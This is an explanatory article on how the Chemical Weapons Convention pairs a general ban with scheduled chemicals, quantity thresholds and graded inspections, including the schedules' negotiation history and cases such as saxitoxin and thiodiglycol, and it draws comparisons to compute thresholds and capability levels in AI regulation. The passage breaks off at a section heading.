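# The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules and graded inspections as a model for tiered AI rules

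## The general prohibition and its four levels of inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an arms control treaty, in force since 29 April 1997, under which countries renounce chemical weapons and open parts of their civilian chemical industry to international inspectors. It bans holding any toxic chemical as a weapon. It also uses lists of chemicals and yearly quantities to determine which factories must report their work and which of them inspectors may visit. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections.

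Some governments and AI developers now sort AI models into tiers too, by the amount of computation used to make them or by what they can do in tests. The question is whether AI rules can pair a broad ban with inspections graded by risk, as this convention does. The convention already serves as a precedent for rules on one military use of AI, autonomous weapon systems, which select targets and apply force without further human intervention once someone activates them. Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who writes about these weapons, places the convention among the "two-tier" agreements, which prohibit some things outright and restrict others. Her second tier, however, consists mostly of limits and duties for armed forces, which are a separate matter from graded inspections of civilian industry.

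### The general-purpose criterion

Article I obliges each state party (a country bound by the convention) never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and never to help anyone else do so. Under the general-purpose criterion in Article II, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* gives the full wording.

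The Convention's definition of chemical weapons begins with "toxic chemicals and their precursors". A chemical is toxic if its chemical action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm humans or animals. This applies regardless of its origin or how it is made, so a plant poison counts as much as an industrial gas. A precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in making a toxic chemical. Taken alone, this wording would outlaw much of the chemical industry.

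The exception follows: "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Article II names four groups of such purposes:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

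OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention defines only the permitted purposes for toxic chemicals, so a toxic chemical without a permitted purpose is banned by default.

Finally, the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", a condition the OPCW calls the principle of consistency. A government that tests gas masks can justify a small stock of nerve agent, but hardly a warehouse of it. The condition matters in practice because an inspector can weigh a stock and compare it with the stated need, whereas intention is hard to observe.

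Article II also covers munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use with them. These items and the chemicals count as chemical weapons "together or separately", so an empty shell designed for this purpose is a chemical weapon even if the agent is in another building.

Phosgene shows how the rule works. Manufacturers use it to make foams, coatings, plastics and pharmaceuticals, according to OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a visual guide for diplomats. Armies used it in the First World War, where it injured the lungs until they filled with fluid. Phosgene that a plastics company keeps for its production line is an industrial chemical, but it becomes a chemical weapon if an army fills shells with it. If the company stores many times more phosgene than its line could ever use, it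 can still claim an industrial purpose, but the exception no longer applies because the quantity doesn't fit that purpose.

Because the rule depends on purpose, it needs no amendment when a chemist invents a new poison. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, explains that the criterion was chosen because the convention has to cover future chemicals as well as past ones. Bruun classes chemical weapons with the prohibitions that rest on a physical description of the weapon, which fits this criterion less well, since no physical description separates phosgene for plastics from phosgene for shells. Article II supports her broader lesson, that a prohibition does not need a clearly defined class of weapons, more than her own classification does.

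### Why the lists are separate from the ban

The treaty's three schedules list chemicals for verification, the treaty's term for checking compliance through declarations and inspections. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, which contains the schedules, states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A chemical's absence from them therefore does not permit anyone to use it as a weapon. Chlorine is on no schedule, yet OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* cites it as a common industrial chemical that attackers have recently used as a weapon.

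Article VI requires each state party to make sure that *all* toxic chemicals and precursors on its territory serve only permitted purposes. The state must open a much smaller set to international verification: the scheduled chemicals, the facilities related to them, and certain other plants. National governments are responsible for overseeing everything else. The OPCW mentions export controls, reporting requirements and codes of practice as possible measures, and Article VII requires every state party to make prohibited activities a crime.

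Merging the general ban with the inspection schedules would damage one or the other. If the schedules defined the ban, a state could evade it by using a compound not yet listed, and plastics makers could no longer use phosgene if it were banned by name. If inspections had to cover everything the ban does, inspectors would have to visit nearly every place that keeps something poisonous, with no agreed way to decide where to go first. The schedules give inspectors specific chemicals to count, and they can be incomplete without creating a loophole in the ban.

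Schedule 1, the strictest list, also restricts what a state may do with the chemicals on it. A state party may hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and its national total may never exceed 1 tonne. It may not use them for the ordinary industrial and agricultural purposes that Article II allows for other toxic chemicals. States parties also may not transfer Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the treaty. Listing a chemical can therefore change the law that applies to it, but a weapon made from an unlisted chemical is still unlawful.

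### The four levels

Verification has four levels, one for each of the three schedules and one for other chemical production facilities, which are plant sites that make unscheduled organic chemicals in large quantities. A state party must report a site to the OPCW if its yearly quantity is above the declaration threshold, and the OPCW may inspect the site if the quantity is above the inspection threshold, which is usually higher. The thresholds below come from Parts VI to IX of the treaty's Verification Annex. The descriptions largely follow the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for companies that expect inspectors.

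| Level | Character | Example | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents and close precursors, with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent | Any production at a state's single small-scale facility or for protective purposes; more than 100 g at other facilities | None: every declared production facility is open to inspection |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, a precursor of sulfur mustard and an ingredient in water-based inks | More than 1 kg of BZ (an incapacitating agent), 100 kg of another toxic chemical on the list, or 1 tonne of a precursor | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes respectively |
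| Schedule 3 | Toxic chemicals and precursors that industry uses in large quantities | Phosgene | Production of more than 30 tonnes of one chemical | Production of more than 200 tonnes |
| Other chemical production facilities | Plants whose equipment could make toxic chemicals or precursors | A plant site that makes a solvent such as acetone | Production of more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | More than 200 tonnes in either case |

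The quantities in the table range from 100 grams to 200 tonnes, which is two million times as much. The thresholds generally rise as a chemical's weapons risk falls and its commercial use grows. Separate, detailed criteria determine which list a chemical belongs on.

The gap between the thresholds for declaration and inspection varies by level. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide to the yearly forms, the Schedule 2 declaration thresholds are exactly one-tenth of the inspection thresholds. A company that blends 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol into printing inks in a year must declare the site, but the amount is too small for a routine Schedule 2 inspection. At 12 tonnes the site becomes open to one, and it remains so for the next three calendar years even if production stops, because the Schedule 2 test includes amounts from the previous three years. Under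 Schedule 1, any facility that must declare its production is also open to inspection, but a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine has nothing to declare.

The levels also differ in which activities they count. Schedule 2 covers producing a chemical, processing it (physical work such as mixing or purifying) and consuming it (turning it into something else). For Schedule 3, only production triggers a plant declaration. A factory that buys 500 tonnes of phosgene and converts it all into plastics declares no plant site under that schedule, but the plant that made the phosgene does. At the fourth level, the machinery matters more than the substances. According to the UK government guide, these plants are watched because they are versatile. Compounds of phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine have a lower reporting threshold, so the part of the industry that makes them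 gets closer attention. Sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons are exempt.

### Declarations, routine inspections and the OPCW

A declaration is a state party's formal report to the OPCW. The first is due within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force for that country, and further ones follow every year. Companies send their figures to their own government, which passes them on. In the United States, they report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce. A typical plant declaration gives the site's owner, address and main activities, with the quantity and purpose of each chemical above the threshold. States parties must also forecast the coming year's activity for scheduled chemicals, but not for other chemical production facilities. The lower levels require less detail. A Schedule 3 producer, for example, gives its output as a range,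 such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Firms worry about trade secrets, and BIS's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook* (2025) says that US law exempts certain confidential business information from public disclosure. The OPCW still receives facility data and shares some types with other states parties on request.

Routine inspections check those declarations and do not require suspicion of wrongdoing. Inspectors compare a site's records and equipment with what the state party declared and look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. At Schedule 2 sites, they also check that nobody has diverted a listed chemical to a prohibited use. Inspections of riskier sites give less notice and allow more time, from 24 hours' notice and no time limit at Schedule 1 facilities to 120 hours' notice and a one-day visit at Schedule 3 sites and other plants. The UK government describes the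 system as a way to build confidence among states parties and deter violations. However, routine inspections cover only sites that a government has declared.

A state party that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a challenge inspection of any site, including undeclared ones. Inspectors may arrive with only 12 hours' notice. This procedure comes much closer to covering everything the treaty bans, because it doesn't depend on schedules or thresholds. But it requires one government to be willing to accuse another, and no state party had ever requested one when the UK government wrote its guide. Separate rules govern investigations after an alleged chemical attack.

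The OPCW runs this system and gives states parties a place to consult. Every state party is automatically a member, and TASS (2026), the Russian news agency, puts their number at 193. All of them sit in the Conference of the States Parties, the principal organ, which approves the budget and elects the 41-member Executive Council. The Council supervises the Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff that includes the inspectors. Under the treaty, the organisation must inspect in the least intrusive way that is still effective and request only the data it needs. It cannot prosecute companies, and criminal penalties are left to national courts. If the Council finds a problem, it can ask the government concerned to fix it within a set time, inform the other states parties, or take the case to the Conference.

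### Three terms from AI regulation

Tiered AI rules use the term *training compute* for the total number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). During training, a developer's computers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large body of data. Training compute is different from a computer's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. For the language models behind chatbots, a common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

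A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, such as a duty to notify a regulator. It resembles the convention's declaration thresholds in that a company can calculate its training compute from its own records and usually estimate it in advance, as a chemical plant forecasts next year's output. A regulator cannot tell from either compute or tonnage what anyone intends to do with the product.

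A *capability level* is a category that a developer or regulator assigns to a model based on how it performs on tests of what it can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Testers might check whether the model can break into a computer network unaided, or whether it gives an untrained person real help with a chemical weapon. Two models trained with equal compute can have different levels because developers use different data and methods. A capability level is closer to a judgement of how dangerous a chemical is than to a count of how many tonnes a factory makes.

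## How chemicals were sorted into three schedules

Governments worked out the schedules at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. The Conference set up a committee on chemical weapons in 1980, and from 1984 delegations built a joint draft known as the "rolling text". They adopted the finished convention on 3 September 1992, after 12 years of negotiations, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide for diplomats and researchers, records the draft and the disputes over it as of the end of 1989.

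### From toxicity to risk

The 1989 draft still contained an older system that sorted chemicals by measured toxicity. Its definition of a chemical weapon used toxicity thresholds to separate "super-toxic lethal", "other lethal" and "other harmful" chemicals, and an annex gave standard procedures for measuring toxicity. Two laboratories can check such measurements against each other, but toxicity alone was a poor guide to which factories inspectors should visit.

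Many compounds are highly toxic, but few make good weapons. Bernauer writes that there may be thousands whose precise toxicity nobody knows. Italy argued in a working paper that the link between toxicity and use in weapons was weak. An army also needs an agent that has suitable physical and chemical properties and that it can make cheaply, in large amounts, from domestic raw materials.

A toxicity ranking also misses precursors, which may do little harm by themselves. This problem was pressing in the 1980s because the United States had decided to produce binary weapons, munitions in which two chemicals mix in flight to form the agent. Bernauer thought the ingredients might become less toxic as the science advanced, and might even be substances in wide commercial use.

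In 1985 Sweden proposed sorting chemicals by the risk they posed to the treaty, based on the extent to which each had been or might be used as a weapon. Group I contained the most dangerous substances and group III the least dangerous, and each group had its own rules for declaration and verification. Delegations discussed the plan in 1986, and their committee adopted the basic approach, which later developed into the three schedules.

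By 1989 the delegations used "risk" to cover both a chemical's hazard, including its toxicity, and the purposes for which someone could use it. They also considered how listing a chemical would affect peaceful industry. Toxicity therefore remained one factor among several. *Fundamental Provisions*, a page from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), lists toxicity, history of use in chemical warfare and commercial utility as the basis for selecting chemicals.

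Bernauer notes that delegations might have to put an important precursor in Schedule 3 if industry made very large amounts of it, even though its role in making weapons would justify Schedule 2. Schedule 2's stricter inspections would otherwise strain the new organisation's resources or disrupt too much ordinary business.

This grading mattered little in practice until governments accepted inspectors in civilian factories. The Soviet Union and its allies refused on-site checks on the chemical industry until 1987. Once they agreed, work on the lists moved quickly, and delegations had to settle how much of a Schedule 2 chemical should trigger a declaration. The United States tied the quantity to military significance, arguing that a few grams from a laboratory cannot threaten a country. East Germany replied that nobody could agree on what was militarily significant, since that depends on the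 operation and the theatre of war. It proposed a separate threshold for each precursor, based on how much of it a state would need to make one tonne of a Schedule 1 agent. The final treaty follows the American scheme, including the 1 tonne and 10 tonne thresholds the United States had suggested for precursors.

In Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*, the historian David Lee gives much of the credit for the finished lists to Bob Mathews, an Australian defence scientist. Mathews advised his country's delegations from 1984 to 2017, according to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Lee writes that Mathews drafted the schedules, the provisions for revising them and the verification protocols after a 1989 conference in Canberra. But the draft that Bernauer describes already contained three lists with many of their present entries, so Mathews completed a structure that Sweden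 and others had begun.

### What the guidelines weigh

The final guidelines, which the OPCW publishes in the Annex on Chemicals, list criteria that governments must weigh when they consider a chemical for a schedule. A chemical need not meet all of them. The criteria for each schedule cover both the danger a chemical poses to the convention and the extent of its legitimate use.

| Schedule | Danger to the convention | Legitimate use |
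|---|---|---|
| 1 | A state or group has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon. Otherwise it poses a high risk because it closely resembles a Schedule 1 chemical in structure and likely properties, because its toxicity and other properties would enable its use as a weapon, or because it may serve as a precursor in the final single stage of producing a Schedule 1 toxic chemical | Little or none |
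| 2 | The chemical poses a significant risk because its toxicity and other properties could enable its use as a weapon, or because it is important in producing a chemical in Schedule 1 or Schedule 2, part A. It may also be a precursor in a reaction at the final stage of forming one | Industry does not produce it in large commercial quantities |
| 3 | A state or group has produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon. Otherwise it poses a risk because its toxicity and other properties might enable such use, or because it is important in producing a chemical in Schedule 1 or Schedule 2, part B | Industry may produce it in large commercial quantities |

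The wording about danger weakens with each schedule, from "high risk" to "significant risk" to "a risk", and from "would" to "could" to "might". Past use as a weapon counts towards both Schedule 1 and Schedule 3, so the extent of a chemical's peaceful use, rather than its history, can decide between them.

None of the criteria contains a number. They omit the negotiators' toxicity values, and the Annex sets no tonnage for "large commercial quantities", so the upper boundary of Schedule 2 is uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Introduction to Industry Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2004), a guide for American companies, states that industry may produce Schedule 2 chemicals in large commercial quantities, which contradicts the Annex, the authoritative text. The error is understandable, because Bernauer reports that firms were already making considerable quantities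 of some Schedule 2 precursors in the 1980s.

Many entries name a whole family of chemicals, so the schedules cover far more compounds than they have entries. FAS's *Guidelines for Schedules of Chemicals*, a copy of the original lists, has 12 entries in Schedule 1, 14 in Schedule 2 and 17 in Schedule 3. A family entry includes every chemical that fits its description, even one that no chemist has yet made. It can also include ordinary products, so one broad Schedule 2 entry for phosphorus compounds exempts the insecticide fonofos by name.

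The negotiators kept the detail in an annex so that governments could revise it without formally amending the treaty. France wanted a scientific council to watch for new developments, and East Germany proposed an open "waiting and warning list" of suspicious chemicals that were not yet on a schedule. States parties have since revised the annex, adding entries to Schedule 1 in 2019.

### Five chemicals under the guidelines

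Sarin meets every criterion for Schedule 1. The Soviet Union included it among the chemical munitions it showed to visiting diplomats in 1987, and Lee lists it among the agents Iraq used against Iran. It is lethal enough to serve as a weapon and has little or no peaceful use.

**Ricin**, a poison found in castor beans, was harder to place. According to Bernauer, no state had yet turned it into a weapon. Western delegations wanted the treaty to cover natural poisons, called toxins, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans toxin weapons but has no international verification. The Soviet Union and its allies thought the earlier ban was enough, until Moscow changed its mind in the second half of 1989. Governments still disagreed about where to put ricin and saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. Some proposed Schedule 2, while others wanted both in Schedule 1 as "markers", or examples, of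 the wider class.

Negotiators chose Schedule 1 for ricin. The guidelines support this choice even if ricin has no military history, because a chemical with little or no peaceful use can qualify if it has lethal toxicity and other properties suited to weapons use. The United States had also proposed a special class of "ultra-toxic chemicals", probably toxins, with a production limit of 10 grams a year, but the final Annex contains no such class.

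Thiodiglycol is far less toxic than ricin. It is scheduled because it is a late-stage precursor of sulfur mustard, and on danger alone it comes close to the Schedule 1 criterion for precursors. But ink makers and other firms use it, so it cannot meet the condition of "little or no use" and is in Schedule 2 instead.

Phosgene has a military history like that of a Schedule 1 chemical, but it is in Schedule 3 because plastics makers use it in very large quantities. If the guidelines were based only on danger, it might be in the same schedule as sarin.

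**Acetone**, a common solvent, is on no schedule. It is not toxic enough to serve as a weapon, and governments have not judged it important enough in making any scheduled chemical to list it as a precursor. Its huge commercial output alone doesn't qualify it, because every schedule also requires some danger. It still counts towards the fourth level as a "discrete organic chemical", the treaty's term for an identifiable carbon compound, with a few exceptions such as carbon's oxides.

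### BZ, amiton and PFIB

Schedule 2 is mostly a list of precursors, but its part A contains three toxic chemicals that did not fit well in the other schedules. All three have lower thresholds than the precursors, and BZ, which the Annex marks with an asterisk, has an even lower one than the other two.

The 1989 draft listed BZ in Schedule 1 with sarin and sulfur mustard. Bernauer counts it among the chemical warfare agents, which gives it a strong claim under the first Schedule 1 criterion. Its later move to Schedule 2 looks like a compromise between the two lists. The move spared users the Schedule 1 limits on uses and quantities, but a special threshold meant that the rules still covered even small-scale producers.

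Delegations could also have put amiton in Schedule 1, because it is chemically related to VX, a Schedule 1 nerve agent, and structural resemblance is one of the criteria for that schedule. The United States proposed it in 1989 for the part of Schedule 2 set aside for poisons without a history as weapons. At the time, it was the only chemical delegations had agreed to put there.

PFIB (perfluoroisobutene) raised a different difficulty. Bernauer mentions it when discussing toxic chemicals that industry makes only as by-products, sometimes in rather large quantities. Britain examined it as an example of why such chemicals would cause trouble, because a rule based on production would cover companies that did not want to make the substance and had no customers for it. PFIB still went into Schedule 2. Its placement can be reconciled with the condition about large commercial quantities because companies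 do not set out to produce it for sale.

### The failed fourth list and the fourth level

These placements grew out of a larger dispute. A 1985 proposal called for a fourth schedule of super-toxic lethal chemicals that no one was using in weapons, and it entered the rolling text in 1987. Its supporters wanted to cover "novel agents", which a state might turn into weapons in future, and to find factories able to switch quickly to making nerve agents. A plant that handles very poisonous chemicals already has some of the necessary equipment and safety systems, even if everything it makes is legal.

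The chemical industry in most Western countries opposed the idea. Much of the relevant work took place in commercially sensitive research laboratories, especially pharmaceutical ones, and the proposed inspections were almost as intrusive as those for Schedule 2. Italy wrote its paper on the weak link between toxicity and weapons as part of this argument. Western governments also turned against the list, leaving only the Soviet Union and its allies in support. In 1989 negotiators dropped it and moved its subject matter into Schedule 2.

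That left the factories. The Netherlands had warned that a plant capable of making Schedule 1 chemicals might go undeclared if it happened to make nothing on the other lists. Two governments proposed ways to inspect such plants without a fourth list:

- West Germany proposed "ad hoc checks" in 1988. Each government would register its chemical plants above a certain production capacity, and inspectors would choose some of them at random. A check would last a few hours and establish only that the plant was making no undeclared scheduled chemicals.
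- Britain proposed "ad hoc inspections" in 1989. Any state party could request one at any kind of site, civilian or military, without alleging a violation. Quotas would limit how many inspections a country had to accept.

Critics of the German plan feared that inspectors would visit thousands of irrelevant plants, and that an organisation that could choose its own targets would lose its reputation for independence. Many delegations thought Britain's version amounted to a challenge inspection. The United States first objected that nobody could know what gap remained until the rules for challenge inspections were settled, but later supported both proposals. Delegations were still arguing at the end of 1989.

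A later negotiating paper in the United Nations digital library describes industry verification as "basically agreed upon" for Schedules 1, 2 and 3 and related facilities, which leaves out plants that make only unscheduled chemicals. Lee credits Mathews with widening the scope of industry verification. In March 1992, Australia presented a complete draft treaty to speed up an agreement, and the German chairman of the negotiations, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, then put together the final compromise. China and Pakistan had wanted weaker language because they feared overly intrusive inspections of their chemical industries, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

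Like the West German plan, the fourth level in the finished treaty has inspectors make short visits to ordinary chemical plants. But the German registers would have listed plants by production capacity, whereas the treaty counts what a plant produced in the previous year. Negotiators first tried to identify capable factories through a list of poisons and turned to the factories themselves after industry and Western governments had rejected the list, which may explain why the fourth level came late.

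### What industry did and what it won

Companies joined the negotiations late, when a treaty suddenly seemed possible. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members accounted for about 90% of American chemical production, announced its conditional support in October 1987. It wanted protection for trade secrets, opposed any expansion of the planned inspections and argued that no routine inspection system could be foolproof. European and Japanese associations took similar positions, and from 1987 their experts met negotiators regularly in Geneva.

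Governments tested the draft rules in factories. Australia reported on a trial inspection in June 1986, according to the CBW Events catalogue, and the Soviet Union formally proposed a wider programme in February 1988. By the end of 1989, 18 countries had submitted results, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Brazil and Switzerland. Most had chosen plants that made or used Schedule 2 chemicals.

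The trials exposed practical problems that the draft had not resolved. In a factory that makes many products with the same equipment, inspectors had trouble deciding which part counted as the facility under inspection. They found that auditing a company's records might reduce the need to take chemical samples, which can reveal trade secrets. Japan proposed inspecting in steps and stopping early if inspectors found nothing wrong at one of them. West Germany tried its ad hoc checks in June 1989 and reported that a few hours were enough to show, with a high degree of certainty, that a plant was doing nothing forbidden. Because West Germany was judging its own proposal at a plant on its own territory, this is weak evidence of how the method would work against a state determined to cheat.

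The chemical industry publicly backed the convention at a conference in Canberra in September 1989. The United States and Australia had planned a meeting about trade in weapons ingredients, but many non-aligned countries suspected it was a way to impose export controls on them. The organisers changed the theme to support for the convention, and representatives of 66 states attended. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported a pledge from representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers, who had previously been divided over inspections. The Australian prime minister's statement in PM Transcripts called it the industry's first collective declaration of support.

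The pledge gave governments a better chance of getting the treaty through their parliaments. In return, industry got much of what it wanted. The Bureau of Industry and Security credits American companies with a key role in developing the Confidentiality Annex, the part of the treaty that protects business information. The 1989 draft of that annex already provided for graded classification of documents and secrecy agreements with individual inspectors, and it let a government point out sensitive equipment unrelated to an inspection. Negotiators also dropped the fourth schedule, as companies had wanted.

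Small research laboratories gained an exemption. The Soviet Union wanted every facility that made a Schedule 1 chemical to be declared and approved by its government, and many non-aligned states also favoured stricter verification. The United States thought international checks were unnecessary for laboratories making less than 100 grams a year, and Western governments feared that inspections would hinder research and expose pharmaceutical secrets. The final rules for medical and research laboratories are close to the American position.

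Some delegations, including Sweden, thought the concern for confidentiality was exaggerated, since a well-designed inspection would request only the information needed for verification. Others objected that the draft provided no routine inspections for Schedule 3 plants, and that inspectors checking a declared unit might never see an undeclared one on the same site. A few experts concluded that a complete ban could not be verified.

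The industry's influence did not always favour fewer inspections, as Western companies appeared to support ad hoc checks. Bernauer suggests they did so out of self-interest, because if the organisation had a fixed budget, more time on brief visits to ordinary plants would leave less for Schedule 2 sites, where companies feared inspectors most. The fourth level therefore widened the treaty's reach in a way that at least part of the industry could accept, but it also committed inspectors to many more plants, most of which would never have anything to do with weapons.

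## Saxitoxin and thiodiglycol under Schedules 1 and 2

Governments and companies face much heavier requirements under Schedules 1 and 2, the two strictest, than under the short visits to ordinary plants that are the lightest part of the system. Schedule 1 limits how much of a chemical a country may have, while Schedule 2 lets companies use any amount for lawful purposes if they can account for it. In the treaty's first years, the Schedule 1 limits obstructed lawful users of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. Thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical used in printing inks, illustrates how inspectors check a company's account of a chemical that could also serve as a weapons precursor.

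### The limits on Schedule 1 chemicals

Certain single-celled marine organisms make saxitoxin. When they multiply into a bloom, or "red tide", mussels and other shellfish filter them from the water and store the poison in their flesh. People who eat the shellfish can die of paralytic shellfish poisoning. Food-safety laboratories need small amounts of pure saxitoxin to test shellfish, and researchers use it in experiments to block the sodium channels of nerve cells.

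The national ceiling of 1 tonne covers all Schedule 1 chemicals together, so a country with 900 kilograms of a nerve agent could hold at most 100 kilograms of all the others combined. Part VI of the convention's Verification Annex also bars a state party from acquiring more than 1 tonne in any year, whether it makes the chemicals, imports them or takes them from old weapons stocks.

A country that makes these chemicals must normally do so at one "single small-scale facility" that its government has approved. The treaty limits the equipment there as well as the output. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. Inspectors check the vessels on their first visit, and measuring a vessel is much easier than proving how much a plant has made over a year.

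The treaty allows some production elsewhere:

| Place of production | Permitted purposes | Yearly limit | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | The national ceiling of 1 tonne | Yes |
| One other facility for protective work | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg at each | Yes |
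| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g at each | No |

Protective work, such as testing gas masks, does not qualify for the laboratory exemption. Even a few grams for this work must come from one of the first two places in the table, presumably because armed forces do much of it and would also be the ones using a chemical weapon.

A government must describe a new facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before work begins. Before the facility opens, the government must also conclude a facility agreement, which sets standing terms for how the OPCW will inspect the site. It then reports each year on what the facility made, used and stored, including the largest quantity in storage at any time, and submits its plans for the next year at least 90 days in advance. Inspectors visit the site and can also monitor it with installed instruments. The treaty bases the frequency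 of visits on risk rather than setting a fixed number. The UK government says British Schedule 1 sites are inspected every two or three years on average.

Few countries have such facilities. OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) reports that 24 states parties had previously declared one and that 21 of them submitted their 2026 plans on time.

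### The 30-day notice and shellfish testing

A state party may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another state party, which may not pass them on to a third country. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before each transfer. The original rule set no minimum quantity, and the American export regulation, BIS's *Advance notification and annual report of all exports of Schedule 1 chemicals*, applies the general duty to exports "in any quantity".

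This soon caused trouble for food-safety laboratories. OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) reports on a two-day meeting of scientists and government experts about the problem. More than 30 countries had monitoring programmes for shellfish poisoning. The only internationally accepted test was the mouse bioassay, in which a technician injects mice with shellfish extract and times how long they survive. Laboratories calibrate the test with a known amount of saxitoxin, so they need regular supplies. One supplier shipped it in units of 360 micrograms, dissolved in a few millilitres of diluted alcohol. The amounts needed for monitoring were far below a lethal dose for one person.

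Laboratories had once received new supplies within days, but under the treaty delivery could take as long as six or eight weeks. The notice period explains about four of those weeks, and national paperwork may explain the rest. In the United States, for example, federal regulations normally require importers of Schedule 1 chemicals to notify the government 45 days ahead (eCFR).

Nobody can predict a red tide accurately, so a laboratory could run out of saxitoxin just as contaminated shellfish reached the market. The scientists at the seminar concluded that the delay put lives at risk. It also threatened seafood exporters, because importing countries increasingly required a recognised test. The danger to life was plausible, but the OPCW report records no death that followed a late delivery. Switching to another test would not have solved the problem quickly, because validating a new method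 could take several years and would also require shipments of saxitoxin.

Researchers faced a more serious obstacle in getting tritiated saxitoxin, which some experiments and newer tests need. It contains radioactive hydrogen, which makes the molecule easy to trace. Every country that could not purify the toxin itself had lost its supply, and some research programmes, including work on antidotes, had stopped completely. The ban on passing chemicals to a third country may have been the cause. If one country purified the toxin and a company in a second country added the tritium, that company could not export the product to a third.

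The transfer rule was out of proportion to the rest of the Schedule 1 regime. Two governments had to give a month's notice before even one of the 360-microgram units crossed a border, although a research laboratory could make almost 100 grams of saxitoxin a year, enough for more than 270,000 units, without declaring it.

Thirteen scientists at the seminar signed a statement saying that transfers of less than 5 milligrams would meet urgent research and health needs. States parties then changed the Verification Annex under Article XV, which covers amendments and simpler technical changes. Since 31 October 1999, the waiting period has not applied to transfers of 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes. That is enough for 13 of the 360-microgram units. The governments must still notify the OPCW, but can do so at the time of the transfer.

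The change is narrower than the scientists' request. It mentions only medical and diagnostic purposes, so a biologist who orders the same vial for basic nerve research apparently still has to wait. The ban on onward transfers, a possible obstacle to tritiated saxitoxin, also remains.

The change took effect two and a half years after the treaty entered into force, and governments had to correct the new paragraph in March 2000. They also had to change their own laws. OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000) reports that Finland was the first to notify the organisation of an amended law, which took effect on the same day as the treaty change. Other countries were still preparing theirs in January 2000. American importers now give three days' notice of the exempt shipments instead of 45.

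Saxitoxin stayed in Schedule 1. The problem was that one duty had no lower limit, and governments could fix that without reopening the argument about which schedule the toxin belonged in.

### A year of thiodiglycol at an ink factory

Schedule 2 has no national ceiling and no rule about the size of reaction vessels. A hypothetical British ink maker that blends 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year is above both the declaration and inspection thresholds, but it may continue, or double the amount, without asking the OPCW for permission.

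At least 60 days before each calendar year begins, the government must send the OPCW a forecast of how much thiodiglycol the site will process and when. If the company later plans extra work with the chemical, the government must declare it at least five days before the work starts. Within 90 days of the end of the year, the government must report what the site actually did.

The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) explain what the company must report about the past year. The company identifies every plant on the site that handles thiodiglycol and states whether the plant's equipment is used only for thiodiglycol or also for other chemicals. It gives the total amounts it processed, imported, exported, bought or sold within the UK, and disposed of, with imports and exports broken down by country. The form also includes questions about suppliers and customers.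 A company that makes a Schedule 2 chemical must also report the most its plant could produce if it made nothing else.

A company cannot avoid these duties by dividing the work among several plants on one site. In one British example, three plants make 50, 30 and 45 kilograms of a chemical with a 100-kilogram threshold. Each is below the threshold, but the site's total is 125 kilograms, so the company must report all three. It is a crime to knowingly give false information or, without a reasonable excuse, to fail to return the form.

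Once the ink leaves the factory, it may fall outside the rules, so a printer who buys it may have nothing to declare. The treaty generally exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 chemical, unless someone could easily recover enough of it to pose a risk.

The company also gives its declaration one of four confidentiality classes, from "not restricted" to "highly protected". The UK government tells firms to choose the lowest class that fits and to keep the upper two for exceptional cases, such as a process awaiting a patent. Even "not restricted" information stays in secure areas, and officials ask the company before releasing it.

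### The initial inspection

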